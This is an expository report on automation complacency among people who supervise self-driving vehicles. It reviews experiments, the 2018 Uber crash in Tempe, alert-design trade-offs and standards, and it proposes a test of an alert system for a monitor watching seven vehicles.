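Around 2000, the psychologist Neville Moray objected that researchers were calling people complacent whenever they missed a failure, without working out how often they should have checked. Even an ideal monitor misses events that begin and end between two checks. To show that an operator was complacent, researchers have to show that the operator checked less often than an ideal monitor would have, whether or not the operator missed a failure.

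A simple model can supply such a standard. Suppose each check takes c seconds of the monitor's attention, a car fails once every F seconds on average, and each second that a failure goes unnoticed costs as much as d seconds of her attention. If she checks every T seconds, looking costs c/T per second, and finding failures late costs dT/2F. The total is smallest when

T = √(2cF / d).

Suppose a check takes two seconds, each car fails once in 100 hours, and a failure only delays a passenger, so that d is 4. The best interval between checks is then ten minutes. A supervisor who checks car five every ten minutes because it rarely fails is checking as often as she should, even though she will find failures five minutes late on average. If a failure can injure someone and d is 400, the best interval is one minute, and she is complacent if she still checks every ten. If failures become 100 times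 as rare, the interval should grow only tenfold.

The definition refers to the real failure rate, which the supervisor may not know. If a car fails once in 100 hours on average, about 5 per cent of supervisors will see no failure in their first 300 hours. They could reasonably conclude that failures are rarer than they are, and the definition would then class them as complacent even though they had not been careless. The company has records from the whole fleet, so it can estimate the rate much better.

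Some failures also happen too fast for any schedule of checks to catch reliably. The monitor needs 14 seconds to check all seven tiles at two seconds each. If a failure does its harm within eight seconds, she will look at the right tile in time in at most 57 per cent of cases, even if she does nothing else.

Moray's objection is easier to meet when a task has a known list of things to check. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, an automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, compared these with the readings participants looked at, and found that participants checked too few.

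### The argument from reliable alerts

The worry that good alerts breed complacency rests on three premises:

1. People look where looking pays.
2. A reliable alert makes looking pay less.
3. People who look less miss more of the failures that no alert announces.

If all three are true, a better alert makes the supervisor worse at catching silent failures. But it also leaves fewer silent failures to catch, so it may still do more good than harm.

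The classic evidence that people look where they are likely to find something useful comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine detected system malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant at a low or a high level for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

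After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability caught far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people using one whose reliability changed. But when watching for malfunctions was the only task, people caught them very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability. Boredom is therefore a poor explanation, since only watching gauges is presumably more boring than watching them while flying. People seem to have moved their attention to the tasks that needed it.

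Moray's objection applies to this experiment too. Averaged over the session, the constant and changing routines were about equally reliable, so an ideal monitor would have given them roughly the same attention overall. The large difference in detection suggests that one group was looking too little or the other too much, but the result cannot show which.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency depends on workload, appearing when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They concluded that experts are susceptible too and that simple practice does not cure it. Practice should help if people are good at judging where to look, but practice with a system that hardly ever fails mostly teaches them that looking is a waste of time.

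### Looking less, and what it costs

The premise that a reliable alert makes checking less worthwhile follows partly from arithmetic. Suppose an alert catches 99 of every 100 failures, and the person monitoring the cars deals with these at once. Each car then has an unannounced failure only once in 10,000 hours, and the best interval between checks grows from 10 minutes to 100.

| Over 10,000 hours with one car | Without the alert | With the alert |
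| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures that only a check can find | 100 | 1 |
| Best interval between checks | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Average time until she finds one | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Total time that failures go unnoticed | 500 minutes | 50 minutes |

The one failure the alert misses lasts ten times as long as it would have without the alert, but total failure time falls by nine tenths. The supervisor would have to overlook that failure for more than eight hours before the alert left her worse off. This assumes that harm builds up steadily over time, as when a car blocks a street. For failures that do their harm in eight seconds, checking less often adds very little harm, because a check every ten minutes would have caught only about one in 75 of them.

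It is less clear whether real supervisors respond like this. In the experiments on visible events, drivers and robot supervisors who could count on a signal watched the scene less. But in the 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues stressed the difference between constant and changing reliability, rather than between high and low. If people only weighed how often looking was useful, the level of reliability should have mattered most. They may instead have stopped checking once the routine became predictable.

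Research on cars has also produced mixed findings, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). The paper reports that some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself.

### Students, nuclear crews and falling trees

The last premise is almost true by definition for events that a supervisor could have seen. It matters less for hidden events, since looking at the right tile may not reveal them. The 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested a broader version of this premise by comparing lower with higher degrees of automation in 18 experiments. The degree of automation (DOA) rises as the machine takes over more of the work, from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action.

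A higher degree of automation was associated with better routine performance, but it also tended to go with lower situation awareness and worse performance after the automation failed. The average correlations with the degree of automation were 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for situation awareness. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The result for situation awareness is uncertain, since only five of the 11 experiments that measured it found a loss, while four found no effect and two found an improvement.

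The damage was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across six experiments that made this change, its correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. But the study's list of results suggests that only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks. If the correlation holds, an alert that only directs the monitor to tile five should be safer than one that also proposes a path around the van.

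Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, where a computer helped them carry out procedures. The crews' awareness increased with the degree of automation, and their performance after a failure did not get worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

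Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied that a plant valve had failed but the procedure system never had, and that the system may well have helped crews deal with the valve failure. They also objected that the awareness test covered which readings were important, which a trained operator knows without looking, instead of their values. With only eight crews per condition, the experiment might have missed an effect on performance. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them more out of the loop.

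The objection about the valve is decisive for alerts, because the argument from reliable alerts concerns what happens when an alert is missing, and the nuclear experiment did not create that situation. But the reply does not show that the effect exists among professionals, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call that an open question. By 2024 the dispute had moved on to what should count as an automation failure.

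### The missing amber border

An experiment at Coventry University was closer to the case of the monitor and her seven tiles. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, had 24 people monitor 3, 5, 7 and 9 self-driving vehicles in four 15-minute trials. Each vehicle had a section of a 50-inch screen with a forward video, a text message giving its reason for stopping and a stopwatch timing how long it had stood still. Participants had to spot stuck vehicles and hand them over to an imaginary colleague.

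The border around each video showed the vehicle's own assessment of the risk. Green meant the vehicle was not stopped. The border turned amber when the vehicle had been at rest for ten seconds but predicted that it would move again soon. Red meant the vehicle could not predict whether it would be able to move.

In the final event of each trial, one vehicle stood still for much longer than ten seconds and its border did not change. For each participant, half of these events were designed to need intervention, such as when a vehicle stayed put after the light had turned green, and the other half needed none. Bogg and Birrell expected participants to miss more of the vehicles that needed help when the amber signal was absent.

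Participants instead intervened more often without the amber signal, both when the vehicle needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell suggest that a stationary vehicle creates a growing urge to do something, and that the amber signal relieved this urge by giving the impression that the vehicle was aware of its situation. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (correlation 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions involved passengers getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average and often left participants unsure whether anything was still happening.

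The result counts against the simplest form of the complacency argument, in which people take the absence of an alert to mean that all is well. But the amber signal was a poor substitute for an alert that only directs attention, because it also indicated that the stop was probably temporary, so withholding it removed a reason to wait. If the border stayed green, it also indicated that the vehicle was moving while the stopwatch and video showed that it was not, and participants could reasonably have taken the contradiction for a fault.

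The order of events further weakens the comparison. The events without the signal always came last, so participants may have behaved differently because they were tired, more experienced or expecting something to happen before the end. Each participant also faced only two such events that called for an intervention, compared with roughly 34 that had the usual signals.

Participants also had little chance to become complacent. To keep them engaged, Bogg and Birrell had each of the seven vehicles produce an event that called for intervention about once every ten minutes. That made about 42 events an hour, so checking the screen was constantly useful. The experiment did not test what the same people would do on a quiet shift when a border fails to change.

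Participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when a vehicle's message requested help and held back 94 per cent of the time when it did not. Following the messages was usually right in this study, but participants' tendency to follow them gives more reason to worry about automation bias. In a real service, a vehicle that wrongly classified itself as waiting at a traffic light would report this to the monitor, and would probably show amber too.

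Bogg and Birrell recommend confirming when a vehicle is working as expected and giving no message when it is unsure. A supervisor would then have to notice a missing message on one tile out of nine, and in Bogg and Birrell's experiment the absence of a signal also increased unnecessary interventions. Telling the supervisor when the vehicle is unsure seems safer.

### What the car in Tempe knew

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator at the wheel. The main account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

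The car's sensors registered the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, and the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, according to Fortune's (2018) coverage of the board's preliminary report. The final report put the first detection at 5.6 seconds. The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it changed the classification, it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. It recognised the danger of a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact (1.3 in the preliminary report).

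The car gave the operator almost no warning. Ratchet+Wrench (2018), a trade magazine, reported that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control to avoid erratic driving, and that the system was not designed to alert the driver when such braking was necessary. The final report added that the software waited one second after detecting the danger, a delay Uber had built in because it was concerned about false alarms. An alert for a gentle slowdown sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

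The NTSB notes that the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. She was looking down towards the centre console until about one second before the crash, and the board found that her mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It identified her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against their automation complacency among the contributing factors.

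Uber had made that failure more likely. In late 2017 it had cut the number of people per car from two to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and nothing checked in real time whether she was looking at the road. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving.

The operator checked too little by almost any standard, since this was a test car whose failures could kill. According to the board's *Preliminary Report* (2018), she also had to monitor diagnostic messages on a screen in the centre console and tag events for later review, but her phone distracted her, not these tasks. The Tempe crash is therefore a clear case of complacency, but it gives little support to the argument from reliable alerts, because the car had no alert for this danger. Apparently it drove well enough without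 one that she felt able to look at something else.

An earlier alert might have saved Herzberg. The car was travelling at about 43 mph (19 metres per second) and needed about 31 metres to stop with firm braking, so someone had to brake at least 1.6 seconds before impact. An alert at first detection would have given the operator about four seconds to start braking, but an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late to stop the car. However, the software had not identified the object at first detection, and an alert for every unknown object would have sounded constantly. Alerting the operator when an object's classification kept changing might have been a workable compromise.

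### Training, planted failures and questions

If complacency comes from long experience without failures, one remedy is to show people some failures early on. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 participants who ran a simulated process plant with an automated alarm and diagnosis system. During training, some experienced the system missing faults, while the rest were only told that it might fail. The difference matters in practice because staging failures in training takes more preparation than putting a warning in a manual.

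In the 2008 experiment with the list of necessary readings, participants who saw rare wrong diagnoses in training verified later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who did not, but they still checked less than they should have. Both experiments were too short to show whether a failure in the first week would still affect how a monitor works after a year in which nothing went wrong.

Planted failures renew the experience during the job. Airport security software does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. People miss more targets simply because the targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching for tools in simulated luggage missed 7 per cent of them when half of the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did.

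In the model with one failure per 100 hours, planting one failure an hour in each car would make it worthwhile to check each car every minute, if the monitor cared as much about planted failures as about real ones. She would then find real failures after 30 seconds on average instead of five minutes. But checking seven cars would take 14 seconds of every minute, and about 99 of every 100 failures she found would be planted. She might start to treat real failures as planted ones, or be busy with a planted failure when a real one begins. The Bogg and Birrell experiment used planted events to keep people engaged, but it had no group without them, so it cannot show how much they helped.

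Asking supervisors questions is another way to keep them involved. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tried this at Delft University of Technology with eight staff members and students, none professional controllers. Participants watched a simulated air traffic control system that ran by itself, and about every 100 seconds a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar screen. In some runs the questions covered perception and comprehension, and in others comprehension and projection. After 7 or 29 minutes the automation failed, an alarm sounded, and the participant had to direct the aircraft.

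Participants reported a smaller increase in workload after the failure when they had been answering the harder questions, particularly after the long wait, but they did not control the traffic any better. Every participant got questions in every run, so the study cannot show that either kind of question is better than none.

Kim and colleagues doubt that the tool suits real operations, because it distracts people, does not explain what the automation is doing and gives no practice in manual control. They suggest using it in training instead. Their concern about distraction fits evidence that SPAM questions interfere with directing traffic. The questions remain untested as a remedy for complacency, because the alarm in Delft signalled every failure, so nobody had to find one by looking.

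## Designing and testing an alert system

Alerts can fail because they come too late, are usually false, point to the wrong thing, or don't go off. Most design choices make one of these failures rarer and another more common.

### What sets the alert off

The simplest trigger is a timer, such as the ten-second one behind the amber border in the Coventry experiment. A human monitor can understand this rule, and it works even when the software has misidentified why the car stopped. But the average stop in that experiment lasted about 20 seconds, and Bogg and Birrell designed 68 per cent of stops to turn the border amber. A timer that started only when the traffic light turned green would flag far fewer stops, but it would fail whenever the software misread the light.

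The software's uncertainty or a camera at the junction can trigger an alert before the car stops, though neither detects every danger. Combining triggers catches more events, but each one adds false alarms.

### How strict to make it

Suppose a timely alert saves B seconds of trouble and a needless one costs C seconds of attention. If p is the probability of an event, alerting pays on average when

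p > C / (B + C).

If a needless look takes five seconds and a timely alert prevents a street from being blocked for ten minutes, the alert threshold is a probability of 5/605, or 0.8 per cent. By this rule, the frame should turn yellow even when the evidence of a problem is very weak.

The rule assumes that the monitor answers every alert. The detector described earlier caught 95 per cent of events at its original threshold and 79 per cent at a higher one. If monitors answered half of the frequent alerts but 90 per cent of the rarer ones (invented figures), they would catch 47 per cent of events with the original threshold and 71 per cent with the higher one. Raising the threshold can therefore reduce the total number of missed events, even though the detector itself misses more.

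Before anyone hears the alert, the designer can run the detector silently on recorded drives to measure how often it would have sounded and what share of those alerts would have been correct. This test requires few resources, but it cannot show how people will respond.

### More than one grade

A designer can use several alert thresholds instead of one and show the supervisor how likely each alert is to be true. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such likelihood alarms in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task and also judged whether four numbers on a display came from a signal. An automated monitor told them how likely a signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load.

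Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), compared one, two and three grades of alert. They had 44 students decide whether to repair containers of chemicals while also doing sums. The students could not check the containers themselves. All three systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers and were equally sensitive. The last two columns of the table are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of alerts answered by the share that were true.

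| Grades of alert | Share of alerts that were true | Alerts answered | True alerts answered | Needless repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 43% | 38 of 68 | 16 of 29 | 22 |
| Two | Red 88%, yellow 29% | Red 16 of 16, yellow 12 of 52 | 18 of 29 | 10 |
| Three | Red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% | Red 16 of 16, amber 12 of 18, yellow 1 of 34 | 20 of 29 | 9 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with each added grade, mainly because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ reliably. Estimated misses were modestly lower with three grades, but the experiment was so small that it could easily have failed to confirm a drop of that size.

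The students with three grades treated yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that a single alert with a stricter threshold might have worked as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* (2020). The three-grade system and the strict single alert both helped people tell true alerts from false ones better than a lenient single alert did. People missed the fewest events with the strict single alert, although the alert itself missed more events.

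The person monitoring seven tiles can check an alert by looking, so a yellow frame might be more useful to her than a yellow light was to the students. Still, a designer should first try a single strict alert, and add a weaker grade only if people look when it appears.

### Priorities in the control room

Process plants grade alarms by urgency instead of likelihood. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. Three groups saw alarms colored red, orange or yellow by priority, while the fourth saw only white alarms.

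People with white alarms rated the help they got in telling priorities apart. Their ratings on a five-point scale were 2.8 in the first scenario and 2.2 in the hardest. A group that differed only in having coloured alarms gave ratings of 4.4 and 4.1. This is weak evidence, because the question was about the feature the first group lacked.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with white alarms took longer to react, opened more plant diagrams than they needed and found the critical alarm by trial and error. Some followed the wrong procedure first. But colours did not solve the problem of too many alarms. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, and nobody in any group kept to this instruction. Suppressing an alarm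 that should not get attention during an emergency is probably safer than colouring it yellow.

An alarm's location also matters. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Neville Stanton and colleagues, cites research showing that operators tend to acknowledge an intermittent alarm before they have worked out where it comes from. If the signal then stays on among many others, they have trouble finding it again. A frame around tile five avoids this search.

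### Sound, sight or touch

A sound reaches the monitor wherever she is looking, but it interrupts her, and a plain tone does not identify the car that needs her attention. A yellow frame shows her where to look, but she may miss it while writing a report. Vibration can both get her attention and direct it to the right car, as the vest experiment at Cranfield suggested, but people can misread the location or meaning of a tap.

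For most alerts about car five, a frame that silently brightens should be enough. If the supervisor has not looked after a few seconds and time is running out, a tone can follow. The designer has to account for this delay because it uses up part of the eight seconds or more of lead time that she needs. Coventry University reports that too many text messages from the vehicles distracted the monitors in its experiment, and suggests trying speech instead. Speech would leave their eyes free, but spoken messages from two cars cannot usefully play at once.

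### Reasons and quiet displays

An alert that gives a reason, such as "van blocking lane", helps the monitor understand the scene sooner. In interviews after the Coventry experiment, participants valued knowing why a car had stopped and how long ago. For passenger stops, they wanted more information, such as a view inside the car. However, a wrong reason can mislead the monitor, and even a correct one takes time to read.

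Constant explanations can lower awareness. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on a set of simulated cockpit tasks, some of which automation could take over. In half of the sessions, a display showed what the automation was doing and why. The aviators' workload was higher in those sessions, and their comprehension and projection were worse. Named concepts did help Kenny's participants predict a car's behaviour, but those participants only had to watch one car, while the aviators had several tasks competing for their attention. The monitor with seven tiles is in a situation more like the aviators'. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand or only in certain phases of a flight. For the monitor, that could mean a short reason with each alert and the details one click away.

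The designer also has to decide what to show when nothing is wrong. A blank tile border keeps the screen calm, but it looks the same whether the detector has found nothing or has stopped working. A green border shows that the detector is running, but the monitor may take it to mean that the car is safe. A small clock showing when the detector last completed a check would be less likely to give that impression. It would also show if the detector had stopped working, but not if it had mistaken a van for a queue.

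### Alerts that follow the eyes

An alert about something the supervisor has just looked at wastes her attention. If an eye tracker records her gaze, the system can leave out such alerts.

1. It estimates what she knows. Each time she looks at a tile, it stores what the tile showed at that moment.
2. It compares the stored picture with the present one and gives more weight to differences that matter. If car five was moving when she last looked and now stands still, her picture is out of date.
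3. If an important difference lasts longer than a set delay, it marks that tile and no other.

Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, built such a system for a flight simulator. For each instrument, they took the difference d between the present value and the value the pilot last looked at, and calculated

deviation = 1 − e^(−|d|/c),

where c is a difference that counts as large for the task. For speed, c was 30 knots. If the pilot last saw 300 knots and the aircraft is now flying at 330, the deviation is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63. A value above 0.6 that lasted two seconds made a computer voice name the instrument. The delay was three seconds for the route and five for warnings and messages.

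Ten pilots flew for half an hour without the alerts and then half an hour with them. With the alerts, their speed errors fell reliably. Their altitude errors also fell and their route errors rose, but both changes could be due to chance. On average, pilots took 1.2 seconds to look at a new warning with the alerts, down from 4.0 without them, and 3.2 seconds to look at a new message, down from 7.9. These averages fell mainly because the alerts prevented a few very long delays.

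Everyone flew without the alerts first, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. Measuring the time until the first look also favors a system that prompts people to look.

The pilots complained about alerts that came when they were flying within the limits, and a few of these were enough to make them lose trust in the system. A pilot who is following a planned route knows that his position is changing without looking at the map. The system could not represent this kind of projection, so it treated him as unaware. Schwerd and Schulte recommend a longer delay for changes that a pilot can predict.

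Jei, Demir and Sasangohar tested a simpler version in *Eyes on the Mission* (2026). Twenty-five students, most with military training, each commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy with the help of three drones. A message or flashing box appeared if a student did not look at the relevant part of the screen within three seconds of an important event, such as the loss of a drone. Students scored higher with these cues (p = 0.013) on a scale that combined the convoy's condition, the mission time and the number of late strikes reported.

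The gain appeared only among students who did the trial without cues first. Jei and colleagues suggest that the tool may suit people who already know the task, but practice could also explain this pattern. If the cues and practice each add five points, students who get the cues in their second trial improve by ten points, while those who get them in their first trial score the same both times. The cues would then have helped both groups equally, but practice would have hidden the benefit in the group that had them first.

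In the experiment, the cues did not reliably shorten the time students took to decide after an interruption, and 88 per cent of the students said they had not noticed any cues. They may have followed the cues and then forgotten them. The experiment did not measure awareness directly, and a few awareness queries would have made this possibility easier to judge.

Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained software to decide when to highlight information for a supervisor. Their display shows eight readings for each of four delivery drones. A model of human gaze predicts which of the 32 icons a supervisor will look at next, and a simulated supervisor learns what that icon shows. The software loses points for every difference between the simulated supervisor's beliefs and the truth, including 100 points per step for a wrong belief about whether a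 rotor works. It also loses 500 points per step for each active highlight. Highlighting the rotor for one step therefore improves the score only if it corrects the belief more than five steps sooner.

In one example, a drone flew in dangerous wind just as its broken rotor recovered. The software highlighted the rotor, and the simulated supervisor looked at the wind reading and then at the rotor. The highlight disappeared, although the wind was still dangerous. Removing the highlight is sensible if the supervisor is dealing with the wind, but it is risky if she looked at the reading without understanding it. In other cases, the software failed to highlight things it probably should have. Klößner and colleagues present these as early results and have not yet tested the system on people.

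All three systems treat looking at something as understanding it. Suppose the monitor looks at tile five, sees the van and takes it for part of a queue. The system records that she has seen it and withholds an alert she badly needs. Eye trackers are also imprecise. In the cockpit, the average error was about one degree, which is nearly two centimetres on a screen a metre away. That is accurate enough to tell which tile she is looking at, but perhaps not whether she is looking at the van or the cyclist. For dangers that could injure someone, a look should therefore delay the alert, and only an action or an explicit acknowledgement should cancel it.

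The two experiments with people support giving alerts, but they do not show that basing alerts on gaze improves them, because neither compared such alerts with the same alerts given regardless of gaze.

### How many machines and how many alerts

Even well-chosen alerts fail if one person monitors too many cars. Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports the main results of the Coventry experiment, in which each vehicle needed a decision about once every ten minutes. By the earlier fan-out formula (1 + N/I), one person could supervise roughly 40 vehicles if each decision took 15 seconds.

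The 24 participants had the best awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. They could cope with nine for a while. With three, they tended to micromanage and called for help the vehicles did not need. The formula gives a much higher number because it leaves out the time people spend looking at vehicles that turn out to be fine. Five is not a universal limit, because these vehicles stopped often and the trials lasted 15 minutes.

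Other figures vary widely. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review from Coventry University, mentions commercial proposals for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles and expresses scepticism about them. IEEE Spectrum reports a military study in which one person managed over 100 robots and was overloaded only 3 per cent of the time in a demanding trial. A swarm commander can presumably give one order to many robots, while each stuck taxi needs its own decision. A fleet size therefore means little without the rate of stops and a description of the supervisor's tasks.

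Process plants limit the number of alarms directly. Two documents, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British industry guide EEMUA 191, give similar limits for one operator: about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable over the long run, and about one every five minutes is the most an operator can manage. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

The original detector for the seven cars, with 21 alerts an hour, would exceed both limits. But an alarm in a plant is supposed to require action, which can take minutes, while the monitor needs about five seconds to check a tile. Twenty-one checks take her less than two minutes, so the limits are probably too strict for her workload. They would also allow a poor detector, such as one that gave six alerts an hour, all of them false.

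### What the rules ask

BSI, Britain's national standards body, published *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1887) in 2025 as a guide covering people who monitor, assist or drive a vehicle from elsewhere. BSI says the guide deals with how to select and train these people, keep them competent and design their workstations. The guide is not legally binding, and for now BSI limits its scope to development testing and advanced trials.

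Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will legally require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act itself lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

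Self-driving cars fall under separate EU vehicle rules, so Article 14 does not bind them directly. The European Commission must still take the article's requirements into account when it adds to those rules. The article sets no maximum for false alarms and no minimum for awareness. A company that wants to show its supervisors can notice anomalies will have to test them.

### A test for the monitor with seven tiles

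In the plan below, a company tests whether the yellow frame helps, and whether it helps less when the danger is hidden. Wang and colleagues had too few drivers to answer the second question. The company randomly assigns trained monitors to work with or without the frame. Both groups watch the same seven simulated cars for four hours, with short breaks.

| What happens | Number in four hours | With alerts | Without alerts |
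| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible event, correct alert | 2 | Frame turns yellow | No frame |
| Hidden event, correct alert | 2 | Frame turns yellow | No frame |
| Visible event, missing alert | 1 | No frame | No frame |
| Hidden event, missing alert | 1 | No frame | No frame |
| False alert about something in view | 6 | Frame turns yellow | No frame |
| False alert about something out of sight | 6 | Frame turns yellow | No frame |

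The visible and hidden events should use the same scenes. In one version a child stands beside the van, and in the other she stands behind it, where only a camera at the junction can see her. Every hidden event needs a clue, such as a pushchair, so that monitors can still respond when the alert is missing. Each scene should serve as a visible event for some monitors and a hidden one for others, so that an easy scene does not favour either kind of event.

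Alerts are missing only in the last hour. When an alert is missing, both groups see the same screen, so any difference between the groups must come from one group having worked with alerts earlier.

For one visible and one hidden event with a correct alert, the simulation freezes just before the monitor would have to act, and she answers twelve SAGAT queries. Half concern the marked car and half the other six. Two more freezes come at quiet moments, so that a freeze does not give away an event. The queries could include these:

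| Level | About the marked car | About the other cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Which part of the pavement can its camera not see? | How many of them are standing still? |
| Comprehension | Why might it be unsafe to drive on although the lane looks clear? | Which one is waiting for a passenger? |
| Projection | What could enter its path in the next five seconds? | Which one will have to change lanes next? |

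If the alert reads "child behind van", the person monitoring could repeat those words without having understood the scene. The queries are therefore about the consequences of the danger.

The other events run without a freeze, and the simulator records whether she slows or stops the car in time, how much margin she leaves, and how many cars she stops needlessly. An eye tracker records how soon she looks at the marked tile after each alert, which measures compliance, and how long she leaves each tile unchecked when there is no alert, which helps measure reliance. If she responds more slowly to the sixteenth alert than to the second, false alarms may be reducing her compliance, though tiredness could also be the cause.

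The number of monitors needed depends mainly on the interaction, which is the difference between the alert's effect on awareness of visible events and its effect on awareness of hidden ones. Suppose the alert raises awareness scores by 0.8 standard deviations for visible events and 0.3 for hidden ones, and each monitor's two scores correlate at 0.5. The company then needs 64 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference of 0.5. If it split 24 people, the number in the Coventry experiment, into two groups, the chance would be about 20 per cent. Bogg and Birrell chose 24 for a different purpose, to compare four fleet sizes that every participant tried. If the true difference is only 0.25, the company needs about 250 people per group for the same 80 per cent chance.

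Testing the missing alerts takes slightly more people, because each monitor gets only one of each kind. If 80 per cent of monitors without alerts catch the visible event and 60 per cent of those used to alerts do, detecting the difference takes about 82 monitors per group, so the company should recruit about 164. Fewer would be enough if everyone worked both with and without the frame, but people who have just spent hours with alerts may look at the screen differently.

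A four-hour test is expensive, but a short one would miss much of what the company needs to know. People get worse at keeping watch within about half an hour, and in the 1993 flight experiment complacency took about 20 minutes to appear. Monitors also need time to learn how often the frame is wrong. If the six events were packed into one hour, one would occur every ten minutes, and people who checked regularly would find events so often that few would stop checking.

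Even this test would be easier than the real job. A quarter of its alerts are true, compared with 2 per cent for the original detector. An event comes every 40 minutes, whereas seven cars that each fail once in 100 hours would produce one about every 14 hours. If monitors miss more events with the frame than without it even in this easier test, the company has good reason not to install it. If they do better with it, the next step is to give the frame to randomly chosen monitors in a real fleet and compare their logs with those of the other monitors over several months.
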